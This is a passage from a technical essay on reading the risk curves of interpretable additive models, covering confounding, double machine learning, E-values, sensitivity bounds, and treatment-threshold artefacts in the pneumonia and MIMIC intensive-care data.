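In the pneumonia GA2M's heat map for age and cancer, the score falls with age among cancer patients but rises with age among the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the youngest cancer patients had childhood cancers that were still uncured at 18, which differ from the cancers of later life. Without the pair term, the model would add the same amount for cancer at every age, too little for young patients and too much for old ones.

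The heat map alone doesn't show that young cancer patients are the most likely to die, because a patient's score also includes the age curve. Values in the heat map run from about −0.2 to +0.5, so the pair term can raise a younger cancer patient's score above an older one's by at most 0.7. The age curve rises by 0.62 between the under-50s and age 86, which offsets most of that difference. If the two patients match on everything else, their total scores may therefore be nearly equal.

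Besides childhood cancer, the log-odds scale could also explain why cancer appears to matter more in younger patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cancer adds 10 percentage points to the risk at any age, taking a 30-year-old from 2% to 12% and an 80-year-old from 15% to 25%. In log-odds, the increase is 1.90 for the younger patient and 0.64 for the older one. A model that adds up log-odds needs a pair term to fit this difference, and the term's heat map will show cancer mattering most in the young. Van Ness and colleagues report a similar pattern for heart failure, where a wide QRS complex, a sign of slow electrical conduction in the heart, raises the score more in younger people. They offer biological reasons, but the scale may account for some of it.

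Anyone with the pneumonia records could check this by counting the young cancer patients, since that corner of the heat map may be based on very few cases. If there are enough, the next step is to measure the difference in death rates with and without cancer, in percentage points, for each age group. There is an excess risk for childhood cancers to explain only if cancer raises the death rate by more points in the young than in the old.

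## Checking for measured and unmeasured confounding

A curve can stay the same every time the model is refit and still be entirely due to a confounder. Adjusting for the confounder removes this bias only if it is measured well. A small calculation shows how much confounding remains when it is measured poorly.

Let $U$ influence both a feature $X$ and an outcome $Y$:

$$X = U + e_1, \qquad Y = 2U$$

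$U$ and the noise $e_1$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. $X$ has no effect on $Y$. A model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone nevertheless has a slope of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X, Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1$$

If the analyst adds $U$ to the model, the slope of $X$ drops to 0. More often the analyst has only a noisy measure of $U$, $W = U + e_2$, where $e_2$ also has variance 1. $X$ and $W$ are then equally informative about $U$, and the best estimate of $U$ from both is $(X + W)/3$. The best prediction of $Y$ is twice this estimate, so the slope of $X$ falls only from 1 to 0.67. Fitting a flexible curve would not help, because the best fit here is the same straight line.

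Adding more measures of the same quality shrinks the slope only slowly. With $k$ measures, each with its own independent noise, the slope is $2/(k+2)$, which is 0.5 for two measures and still 0.17 for ten. Coarse coding causes a similar problem. If the data record only whether $U$ is above average, a linear model gives $X$ a slope of 0.53.

A yes-or-no column for smoking gives the same value to someone who smokes two cigarettes a day and someone who smokes forty. An author who includes it can truthfully write "we controlled for smoking" when most of the confounding by smoking is still in the curve. Readers can usefully ask how each important confounder was measured, as well as whether it is in the model.

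### Four plots from the subscriber simulation

Dillon and colleagues' simulation of subscription renewals contains both measured and unmeasured confounders. It covers 10,000 customers and eight recorded features: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions, sales calls and the regional economy. The code also generates how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into, but the model isn't given these two variables. The published code contains every coefficient, so we can compare the plots with the true effects.

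| Feature | Direction of the plot | True effect on the log-odds of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Up | +0.70 from the worst economy to the best |
| Ad spend | Up | None |
| Discount | Down | +0.175 from no discount to the maximum of 50% |
| Bugs reported | Up | None, though each bug a customer runs into lowers it by 0.0175 |

Only the plot for the economy, which has no confounder, is right.

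The discount plot has the wrong sign because sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Based on the code, customers whose need is one unit below zero get an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for those one unit above zero. This difference in need changes the log-odds of renewal by 2.52, while the difference in discount changes them by 0.04 in the other direction, so the confounding is about 60 times as large as the effect. Need is also a hidden confounder for bug reports.

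Ad spend differs because both of its confounders are in the model. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily and on customers who upgraded recently, and both groups renew more often anyway. Dillon and colleagues explain that their program tends to produce simple models, and that ad spend conveniently summarizes usage and upgrades. According to the code, less than 0.1% of the variance in ad spend is independent of those two columns.

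This is arguably the most dangerous of the four plots because nobody finds it odd that advertising works. An engineer who is told that bugs improve retention, by contrast, will object. Dillon and colleagues point out that the company would probably discover the advertising mistake only after spending the money.

### Which of these failures carry over to additive models

The plots are SHAP scatter plots of a boosted-tree model, XGBoost. There is little reason to expect a proper additive model to do better, because this one already has the same form as a GA2M. Dillon and colleagues limited each tree to two levels of splits, so no path from the top of a tree to a leaf uses more than two features. The trees add up in log-odds, which makes the whole model a sum of functions of single features and pairs. The main differences from a GA2M are that XGBoost can use any pair and that SHAP divides each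 pair's contribution between the two features.

The failures for discount and bug reports carry over completely. Among customers who match on the other recorded features, those with larger discounts do renew less often, and any model that predicts well from these eight columns has to reproduce that pattern.

The ad spend failure depends on the fitting program. Ad spend is very nearly a function of usage plus a function of the time since the last upgrade, a case of concurvity like that among BMI, weight and height. An EBM tends to share credit among such features, so its ad spend curve would probably rise too, though perhaps less. A greedy program might give ad spend most of the credit or none. An analyst could detect the concurvity by refitting without ad spend and finding that accuracy hardly changes.

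No such check works for the other two features, discount and bug reports. Dillon and colleagues grouped the features by how much information about renewal they share, which correctly placed ad spend next to usage and last upgrade. But discount and bug reports looked fairly independent of the other columns, even though they are the two features with an unmeasured confounder. A table of correlations can help identify measured confounders, but it can't rule out unmeasured ones.

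### Double machine learning

For measured confounders there is a better tool than the plot of a predictive model. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, describe a method that uses flexible models to adjust for confounders but estimates the effect of one chosen feature separately. In its simplest version, it assumes

$$Y = \theta X + g(Z) + \text{noise}$$

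where $Z$ stands for the confounders, $g$ can be any function, and $\theta$ is the effect of raising $X$ by one unit. The steps are:

1. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, train one model to predict the feature $X$ from $Z$ and another to predict the outcome $Y$ from $Z$.
3. For the cases set aside, subtract both predictions from the recorded values. Call what remains $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$.
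4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, then fit a straight line to $\tilde Y$ against $\tilde X$ for all the cases:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum \tilde X \tilde Y}{\sum \tilde X^2}$$

The residual $\tilde X$ is the part of the feature that the confounders can't account for. If the feature affects the outcome, $\tilde X$ should be associated with the part of the outcome that the confounders can't account for.

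Using two models makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either. If the outcome model and the feature model are both slightly wrong, the error in the numerator is the average *product* of their errors, so two errors of 10% produce an error of about 1%. In a single predictive model, an error in $g$ directly biases the coefficient of $X$, as happened with ad spend. Computing the residuals on held-out cases matters because a flexible model partly memorises the cases it trains on, which would make their residuals too small.

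Dillon and colleagues ran this on ad spend, controlling for the other seven features, and got a p-value of 0.85. They correctly found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal.

The result is a little weaker than it sounds. Ad spend varies so little independently of usage and upgrades that, with perfect predictions in step 2, the standard error would be roughly 0.3 in the probability of renewal per unit of ad spend. About 30% of customers renew, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect large enough to double that rate. An analyst with real data should check the confidence interval before concluding that advertising has no effect.

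The method fails for discount, estimating a large negative effect even after controlling for every other recorded feature, because the customer's need isn't recorded. The same limit applies to the opening calculation, where double machine learning with the noisy measure $W$ as the only control gives 0.67, just as the ordinary regression does.

The choice of models in step 2 also matters. Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how the pay for small online jobs affects the time it takes to fill them, using 258,352 observations and twelve different models. The estimates of $\theta$ ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of XGBoost, which explained about 85% of the variance in the outcome, all gave values between −0.04 and −0.06, while the neural networks explained less than 4% and gave the most extreme estimates. It was easy to see which models to trust here. Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying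 several kinds of model and reporting how well each predicts. They also recommend repeating the random division of the data. In another of their examples, estimates of the extra medical spending after a hospital stay ranged from $3,204 to $3,486 across five divisions of the same data.

The simple version also produces one average slope, so it can't confirm a bump or a threshold in a feature plot. To test for either, the analyst has to turn the shape into a comparison, such as diastolic pressure below 50 versus 60 to 80, and estimate that effect.

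### Is it safer to control for more?

When analysts don't know whether a correlated feature is a confounder, Dillon and colleagues say that controlling for it is generally safer. Controlling for something you shouldn't, they argue, tends to hide or split real effects, while failing to control for a confounder tends to produce effects that don't exist.

Adjusting for a mediator can hide part of an effect. For example, holding customer interactions fixed makes a sales call look less useful than it is, but not harmful. Hiding an effect is safe only if missing it does little harm. *Are predictive models enough?*, a blog post on causal inference, mentions a study of whether perfluoroalkyl compounds, a class of industrial chemicals, cause heart disease. The study adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight, which are the pathways through which the chemicals would plausibly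 cause it. A null result from such a study could reassure people about a chemical that harms them.

Colliders break the rule more badly, because controlling for them does create effects that don't exist. The teaching slides *Statistical Rethinking* simulate the education of grandparents ($G$), parents ($P$) and children ($C$), with an unrecorded influence $U$ on parents and children, such as their neighbourhood:

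$$P = G + 2U + \text{noise}, \qquad C = P + 2U + \text{noise}$$

The grandparents' education helps the child only through the parents, so its total effect is +1 and its direct effect is 0. If we control for the parents' education, the slope for grandparents is −0.8. Among families where the parents have the same education, those with better-educated grandparents tend to come from worse neighbourhoods, and the model attributes the neighbourhood's effect to the grandparents' education. The parents' education is both a mediator and a collider, and controlling for it reverses the sign.

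In that example the control comes after the feature. Colliders that come before the feature usually do less harm. The friendship example from Cinelli and colleagues has this form, with two unrecorded causes $A$ and $B$:

$$X = A + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 2B + \text{noise}, \qquad Z = A + B + \text{noise}$$

$X$ has no effect on $Y$, and without $Z$ in the model its slope is correctly 0. Adding $Z$ changes the slope to −0.4 if everything has variance 1. This error is less than half the error of 1 from leaving out an equally strong confounder. The blog post adds that convincing real examples of this pattern are remarkably hard to find. Its author learned an older rule, to control for variables that correlate with the feature and aren't on the causal pathway, and thinks it works quite well.

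The advice can also go wrong in a third way, because controlling for a cause of the feature that isn't a confounder makes the bias from a hidden confounder worse. Suppose that in the opening calculation $X$ is a discount, $U$ is the customer's hidden interest in the product, and $e_1$ is the sales representative's generosity, which affects only the discount. If somebody records generosity and adds it to the model, all the remaining variation in $X$ comes from $U$, and the false slope of $X$ doubles from 1 to 2. Meanwhile, the model goes from explaining half the variance in $Y$ to explaining all of it. Dillon and colleagues say that double machine learning is robust to controlling for such a column and only loses statistical power, but this is true only when there is no hidden confounder.

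Controlling for a possible confounder is usually reasonable if it came before the feature and plausibly affects the outcome other than through the feature. A model meant to estimate the feature's total effect should leave out variables that came after the feature. Letting an algorithm choose from every available column doesn't replace this judgment. The simulations in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) found that double machine learning is sensitive to bad controls, which become more likely as the number of columns grows. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the data can't be used to test directly whether a control is good or whether a confounder is missing.

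### E-values

Nobody can prove that there is no hidden confounder, but it helps to calculate how strong one would have to be to produce the whole association. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) presents a measure of this strength called the E-value.

Suppose a hidden confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most $a$, and is at most $b$ times as common in one group as in the other. Both ratios apply after adjustment for the measured variables. The confounder can then change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

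$$B = \frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

The E-value is the answer when $a$ and $b$ are equal. Setting $E^2/(2E - 1)$ equal to the observed risk ratio $RR$ and solving for $E$ gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

A ratio below 1 needs to be inverted first. If fewer than about 15% of cases have the outcome, an odds ratio can be used in place of the risk ratio.

The chest pain term in the pneumonia model corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.70, and about 11% of the patients died, so the shortcut is acceptable. The inverse of 0.70 is 1.43, and

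$$E = 1.43 + \sqrt{1.43 \times 0.43} \approx 2.2$$

A hidden confounder would need a risk ratio of about 2.2 with both chest pain and death, beyond what the model's other features capture, to produce this association by itself. If it were more weakly associated with one of them, it would need a stronger association with the other. For example, a confounder that changed the risk of death by a factor of only 1.5 would have to be ten times as common in one group, patients with or without chest pain, as in the other.

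VanderWeele and Ding decline to set a threshold for whether an E-value such as 2.2 is large. They say that two- or threefold effects occur in medicine and social science but aren't particularly common, and that a variable with effects that large on both the exposure and the outcome is rarer still. In one of their examples, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants, which gives an E-value of 7.2. In another, the risk ratio between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia was 0.80, which gives an E-value of 1.8, and they consider that evidence much weaker. The asthma term in the pneumonia model also has an odds ratio of 0.80, so its E-value is 1.8 too.

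A confounder that reaches the E-value may not explain the association. Suppose late arrival at hospital multiplies the risk of death by 2.2, and 44% of patients without chest pain arrive late against 20% of those with it. Both ratios are 2.2, but late arrival would produce a risk ratio of only 0.81, not 0.70. To produce 0.70 with both ratios still at 2.2, every patient without chest pain would have to arrive late, and about 45% of those with it. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* proves more generally that the bounds behind the E-value are not always sharp, meaning that sometimes no possible confounder could produce as much bias as they allow.

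An E-value for the estimate alone also doesn't account for sampling noise. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends computing a second one for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For the formula-fed infants, the E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the interval. The paper also recommends that authors name specific confounders they are worried about and compare the E-value with the associations of measured variables. This comparison is the most useful of the recommendations for an additive model, since the model already provides the other features' curves. If several recorded features have a twofold association with death, an unrecorded one might too.

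A more basic problem for the pneumonia curves is that the E-value concerns confounders, while the leading explanations of the asthma term are extra care (a mediator) and hospital admission (a collider). A high E-value would not have made either explanation less likely. VanderWeele and Ding state that the E-value doesn't cover selection bias or measurement error. It also doesn't help if the model has already controlled for the wrong variable.

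### Bounds for machine-learning estimates

E-values suit a comparison between two groups with a ratio as the result. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived a bound that also covers continuous features and works with estimates from double machine learning. It uses shares of variance. Let $R_Y^2$ be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder would explain, and $R_X^2$ the share of the remaining variation in the feature. In the version for a single slope,

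$$|\text{bias}| \le \sqrt{R_Y^2 \cdot \frac{R_X^2}{1 - R_X^2}} \times S$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation left in the outcome after accounting for the feature and the controls, divided by the standard deviation left in the feature after accounting for the controls. The data supply $S$. The analyst has to supply the two shares.

In the opening calculation, $U$ explains all the variance that $X$ leaves unexplained in $Y$, so $R_Y^2$ is 1. $U$ also explains half the variance in $X$, so $R_X^2$ is 0.5. The variance of $X$ and the variance it leaves unexplained in $Y$ are both 2, so $S$ is 1. The bound is therefore 1, which is the entire false slope.

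$S$ also accounts for the case of the generous sales representative. If the controls explain much of the feature but little of the outcome, they leave less variation in the feature, so $S$ rises and any hidden confounding has more influence.

Analysts often summarise the bound with a *robustness value*. A confounder that explained this share of both the outcome and the feature would be strong enough to bring the estimate to zero, but one that explained less of both would not. Chernozhukov and colleagues apply it to a 1991 survey on 401(k) plans, retirement savings plans that some US employers offer. Workers with access to a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than workers without. Controlling for income, age, education and other factors with double machine learning reduced this difference to $9,002. The robustness value, allowing for sampling noise, is 5.4%.

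Whether 5.4% is reassuring depends on which confounders might be missing. Chernozhukov and colleagues worried about unrecorded differences between firms, such as how much an employer adds to a worker's savings. They estimated that these differences could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining variation in access to a plan. The bias would then be at most $4,196, and the effect would still be positive. A confounder as strong as income could overturn the result, but they think it implausible that any feature of a firm matters that much once the model includes income.

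Comparing the hidden confounder to a measured variable in this way is called benchmarking, and a poorly chosen benchmark can make the result misleading. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) used simulated data to study whether buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers of the travel site Booking.com to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. The estimate was 0.123 additional bookings per customer. The main worry was customer loyalty, which the data capture only in part, so the team assumed that the missing part was as strong a confounder as the recorded membership variables. This gave a lower bound of 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling noise. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, below both bounds.

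The effect was positive, as concluded, but its true size was just below even the more cautious lower bound, so the benchmark had understated the hidden confounder. In the company's real analysis, a benchmark based on all the loyalty measures together pushed the lower bound below zero. The company's data scientists and other experts judged confounding that strong to be implausible. They may well have been right, but the conclusion about whether the effect was robust depended on their judgment rather than on the formula.

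The discount in the subscriber simulation shows how far off a benchmark can be. Most people would probably choose monthly usage as the recorded column to stand in for how much a customer needs the product. Based on the code, usage explains about 3% of the variance in discounts, compared with about a third for need.

A high robustness value can be just as misleading. In the opening calculation it is 62%, more than ten times the figure for the 401(k) plans. An analyst would probably call the slope of $X$ very robust, although $X$ has no effect. The robustness value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the slope, and the example includes a confounder that strong.

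## Checking whether treatment decisions shaped the curve

Doctors base treatment on many of the measurements that go into a medical risk model. When the treatment works, it lowers those patients' death rate, and a curve that would otherwise rise can turn downwards. Treatment is a mediator here, so E-values and robustness values can't detect its effect on the curve.

Suppose a blood test has levels from 2 to 5, with higher levels more dangerous. A treatment halves the risk of death at every level. Doctors give it to 90% of patients at 3.5 or above and to nobody below that.

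| Invented numbers | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Risk with treatment | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Share who get treatment | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Observed risk | 10% | 20% | 16.5% | 22% |

The observed risk at level 4 is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.5%, so level 4 looks safer than level 3 even though the illness is worse there. The asthma result in the pneumonia data may have arisen the same way.

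In a sense, a higher reading does help, as the curve suggests. If a laboratory error turned a reading of 3 into a 4, the patient would probably get the treatment, and the average risk of such patients would fall from 20% to 11%. It makes more sense to ask whether patients at level 3 need the treatment than to raise their levels.

A dip appears only if doctors treat enough patients. If they treat a share $p$ of the patients at level 4, the observed risk there is 30% × (1 − $p$/2), which is below 20% only when $p$ is more than two thirds. With half of them treated, the risk would be 22.5%, and the curve would still rise, but more slowly. Treatment can therefore account for much of a curve's shape even when the curve has no dip.

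The curve also contains no information about how the treatment would work at level 3, because nobody there gets it. The observed curve would be the same whether the treatment halved the risk, as in the table, or raised it to 25% through side effects.

### Jumps and dips at round numbers

In their 2025 paper on clinical thresholds, Lengerich and colleagues search risk curves for shapes that treatment decisions tend to produce. They use these distortions as clues rather than trying to remove all the confounding from hospital data.

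Clinical rules often use round numbers. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores of how ill intensive-care patients are, both have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The danger from failing kidneys presumably grows smoothly, so an abrupt change in the death rate at a round number suggests that doctors start treating patients differently at that number.

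The paper describes two such shapes. A *discontinuity* is a jump in risk at a threshold. A *counter-causal non-monotonicity* is a dip, where risk falls as the measurement gets medically worse.

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases to see how thresholds could cause both. The treatment flattens the risk, limits it, reduces the measured substance or gives a constant benefit. For each, doctors either follow a threshold strictly or treat it as loose guidance.

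If the untreated risks are those in the table but treated patients have a 15% risk at any level, the best place to start treating is level 2.5, where the untreated risk reaches 15%. If doctors start there, the observed risk rises to 15% and stays flat. If they strictly follow a threshold of 3.5, the observed risk rises to 25% and then drops to 15%, and everyone between 2.5 and 3.5 has a higher risk than necessary. If they follow that threshold only loosely, the curve has a rounded hump instead of a sharp drop. With a threshold of 2, the observed risk jumps from 10% to 15%, because treatment does more harm than good at that level.

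These simulations show that treatment thresholds can produce jumps and dips, but other things can too. The simulations also count only deaths. If a treatment's benefit is constant, risk will drop wherever doctors start treating, and removing the drop would mean treating everyone. When the treatment is scarce or unpleasant, the drop may reflect a reasonable limit on who gets treated. Lengerich and colleagues leave weighing costs and benefits to future research.

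### Two tests for finding them

The search starts from an EBM with InterpretML's default settings, apart from a larger number of bootstrap rounds (100). The test for a jump then works as follows:

1. Pick a cut point on one feature's curve.
2. Replace the step there with a straight line between the neighbouring cut points, leaving the rest of the curve alone.
3. Compute how probable the recorded outcomes are under each version, and take the difference in log-likelihood:

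$$T = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde f)$$

Here $f$ is the original curve and $\tilde f$ is the version with the straight line. A large positive $T$ favours a jump. The bootstrap rounds give a confidence interval.

For example, suppose 40 of 200 patients just below a threshold die, and 30 of 200 just above it. The step gives these groups risks of 20% and 15%, while the line gives both about 17.5%. $T$ is then 0.87, so the step makes the outcomes only 2.4 times as probable as the line does. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, $T$ is 8.7 and the ratio is about 6,000. Whether a jump of 5 percentage points can be confirmed therefore depends on how many patients are near the threshold.

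The test for a dip uses only the direction of the curve between cut points, with a plus for each rise and a minus for each fall. It drops the flat stretches and applies changepoint detection, which finds where a sequence changes its behaviour, to the remaining signs. Because the test doesn't use the size of the slopes, a reader still has to check whether the dip is deep enough to matter. The project's public code, AdaptInfer's *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), includes tools for both searches.

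In the jump test, the program fits the step to the data but does not refit the straight line, so the comparison favours the step on the cases that trained the model. Boosted trees also tend to draw steps where the true curve is smooth, so it is worth checking whether a jump predicts better than a smooth curve on held-out patients.

### What the hospital records contain

Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to the pneumonia data and to three releases of MIMIC, the intensive-care database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 24,509 hospital stays from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV.

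| Measurement | Shape of the risk curve in MIMIC | Change across the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL in MIMIC-IV, then a sharp fall | The dip grew between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV |
| Sodium | Low from 135 to 145 mEq/L, higher on both sides, but falling from 150 | The fall is in all three |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL in MIMIC-II, then level up to 100 | The rise became much smaller |
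| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, but the one at 80 remained |

The dips are large enough that patients with sodium above 155 had a lower adjusted risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In MIMIC-IV, patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower adjusted risk than patients with healthy kidneys.

MIMIC-IV also records treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could plot how often patients at each creatinine or sodium level got them. Continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock, becomes much more common at a creatinine of 3 and again at 6. Water and electrolyte replacement increases around the sodium level where risk starts to fall.

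The pneumonia curves show similar patterns. Risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and creatinine above 5 is associated with better survival. Risk also climbs quickly as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40, then levels off. This bend is sharper for men than for women, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that doctors followed a threshold more strictly for men. The features don't include treatments, so the only evidence for this explanation is the shape of the curves.

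### Valleys and peaks

Many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, so their risk curves naturally form a valley. A peak is harder to explain biologically, because it would mean a moderately abnormal value is more dangerous than an extreme one. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has both, with a valley around 1 mg/dL and a peak around 3.5. Lengerich and colleagues propose that valleys often mark healthy ranges and peaks often mark hidden confounding, such as an effective treatment that starts at more abnormal values. Their program searches only for peaks.

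The rule is useful for deciding which curves to investigate, but readers can't apply it mechanically. In the invented example at the start of this section, the observed risks at levels 3, 4 and 5 are 20%, 16.5% and 22%. Level 4 is the bottom of a valley, but it is not a healthy level. To recognise this, a reader has to know from other sources which values are normal.

Peaks can also have causes other than treatment. Sparse data probably explain the peak in the pneumonia model's age curve, and filling in missing values with an average can create a false dip that makes the curve next to it look like a peak.

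### When treatment changes at the same value

Lengerich and colleagues present the treatment plots as validation of their explanation. The plots help, since a treatment whose use never changes with creatinine would be a poor explanation of the peak. But doctors give more treatment to patients with worse test results whether or not the treatment works. Extra water is a standard response to high sodium, so doctors would give more of it around 150 even if it prevented no deaths.

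The match for creatinine is also imperfect. Renal replacement first becomes much more common at 3, where the range with the *highest* risk begins. If the therapy were saving many lives there, risk would probably fall. The increase at 6 fits better.

A match with a round number is weak evidence that treatment decisions shaped the curve, unless the change is sharp. In the slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana writes that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". That is reasonable for a sudden change at a blood pressure of exactly 80. But every creatinine value is within 0.25 of a multiple of 0.5, so a broad hump will always be near some round number.

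With the treatment rates, one can also check whether the treatment reaches enough people to explain a dip in the curve. If its use rises from 5% to 15% of patients at a threshold, it can prevent at most the deaths expected among the additional 10%. Unless those patients were much sicker than the rest, even a perfect treatment would lower the overall death rate by only about a tenth, so a much deeper dip would need another explanation.

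### Other explanations for the creatinine peak

People on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine because their kidneys no longer clear it. A reading of 8 may be usual for them, but it indicates an emergency in someone whose kidneys worked last week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of long-term dialysis patients in intensive care die and 40% of patients with new kidney failure do. If long-term patients make up 10% of those with a creatinine of 4 and 60% of those at 8, the death rate falls from 38% to 28%, even though creatinine has no effect on treatment or survival in either group. Dialysis would also be more common at 8, because long-term patients need it regardless of their creatinine reading.

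*Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) reviews a study in which 20.8% of 797 long-term dialysis patients died in intensive care, compared with 54.1% of 1,847 patients who needed renal replacement for a new kidney injury. Across the studies in the review, long-term patients make up 1.3% to 8.6% of intensive-care admissions. In a database the size of MIMIC-IV, that would be roughly 1,000 to 6,600 stays, enough to shape the upper end of the curve. The methods section of the 2025 paper doesn't mention excluding these patients.

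Some studies found no such difference. Chan and Ostermann cite two small ones that matched patients by severity and compared only those on continuous therapy. *Factors associated with poor outcomes of continuous renal replacement therapy* also reports similar hospital death rates for the two groups. But doctors mostly use continuous therapy for unstable patients, so these comparisons leave out the long-term patients who were well enough for ordinary dialysis and who would pull the curve down.

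Removing long-term dialysis patients and refitting the model would show how much of the peak they explain. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some of the peak would remain. The study excluded patients with long-term dialysis or advanced chronic kidney disease and followed 1,600 intensive-care patients who all received dialysis for a new kidney injury. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 had died, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. Adjusting for age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory tests reduced the lower-creatinine group's odds ratio for death from 2.90 to 1.77. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in 694 patients from MIMIC-III.

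Since everyone in this study got dialysis, a lack of dialysis can't explain why the patients with lower creatinine did worse. The paper's explanation is that creatinine depends on more than kidney function. Muscles produce it, so frail and malnourished patients have less, and excess fluid dilutes it. Of the patients with creatinine below 4, 30.1% were overloaded with fluid, against 13.7% of the others, and those below 4 were also more likely to need a ventilator or drugs to maintain their blood pressure. A patient with a moderate reading may therefore have kidneys as bad as those of a patient with a high one, and be sicker in other ways.

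However, high creatinine is a reason to start dialysis, so a patient who gets dialysis at a low creatinine level probably has some other serious problem. Dialysis is therefore a collider, and studying only dialysed patients could create or exaggerate the association. The MIMIC curve covers patients with and without dialysis, so this selection can't explain its peak, but low muscle mass and excess fluid still could.

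### Would earlier renal replacement help?

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of renal replacement could help patients with moderately raised creatinine. Randomised trials have tested a similar change, which is starting renal replacement earlier. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* uses data on 2,927 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury from a trial in 15 countries that compared an early start with a standard one. The estimated difference in 90-day mortality was 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −3.30 to 3.40). Qi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of timing of continuous renal replacement therapy*, pooled 12 smaller trials with 1,244 patients and likewise found no significant effect of an early start on mortality.

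The trials count against the most hopeful reading of the peak, that doctors could flatten it by starting renal replacement sooner. If starting earlier saved many patients with moderate creatinine levels, these trials should have shown some sign of it. But they didn't assign treatment by creatinine level, and they don't show that renal replacement is useless for patients with very high levels, because patients in the standard groups could still get it when they needed it.

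Observational data from the hospital itself are less clear. *The early bird in renal rescue* used MIMIC-IV to imitate a trial of early renal replacement in 7,607 patients. In one statistical model, the hazard of death within 90 days was 35% lower with an early start. In another, there was no benefit and survival was possibly shorter. Plotting treatment rates next to a risk curve involves much less adjustment than either model, so it can't settle their disagreement about whether starting early helps.

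### Sodium above 150

In other data, the fall in risk at high sodium is less clear. Armengol de la Hoz, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality*, analysed 195,568 patients from US intensive-care units. Compared with patients at 135 to 139 mEq/L, the adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.89 for those from 145 to just under 150 and 1.86 for those at 150 or above. Risk therefore levelled off rather than fell, although grouping everyone at 150 or above could hide a fall at the highest sodium levels.

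Unadjusted death rates keep rising, from 18.9% to 21.7% between those two groups. The increase is steeper in *Prognostic consequences of borderline dysnatremia*, where 30-day mortality was 32.1% for patients with mildly high sodium, 39.9% for moderately high and 54.5% for severely high. The MIMIC curve can still fall because it compares patients who match on the other risk factors in the model, so the fall depends on which factors the model holds fixed.

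A mediation analysis by Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, which estimated how much of sodium's association with death runs through reduced consciousness, suggests a possible explanation. The total effect was 0.04 on the study's scale in both high-sodium groups, but the direct effect, with consciousness held fixed, was 0.04 below 150 and only 0.02 above it. An additive model that includes a consciousness score could therefore show risk falling at 150 even if treatment didn't lower it. The intervals are wide enough that the true drop could be small, and reduced consciousness may raise sodium rather than result from it, since unconscious patients can't drink when they are thirsty. Anyone with the MIMIC model could refit it without consciousness scores to see whether the fall disappears.

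Treatment can also come before the measurement. *Is hypernatremia worth its salt?* (Venkatesh, 2024) notes that sodium-rich fluids, some antibiotics and corticosteroids can cause high sodium in intensive care. A patient whose sodium is 155 because of a drug may have a different outlook from one who arrived severely dehydrated. The curve averages over both kinds of patient, so it helps to know whether a reading was taken before or after treatment began.

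In the US data, only 2,067 patients (1.1%) had values of 150 or above. If the share was the same in MIMIC-II, that part of the curve depends on about 260 patients. With a death rate of 20%, sampling error alone would be about 5 percentage points in either direction, and the estimate for patients above 155 would be even less certain. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can create false jumps and rely on bootstrap intervals to flag them, but such intervals were much too narrow in simulations by Fang and colleagues.

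### Comparing the three MIMIC releases

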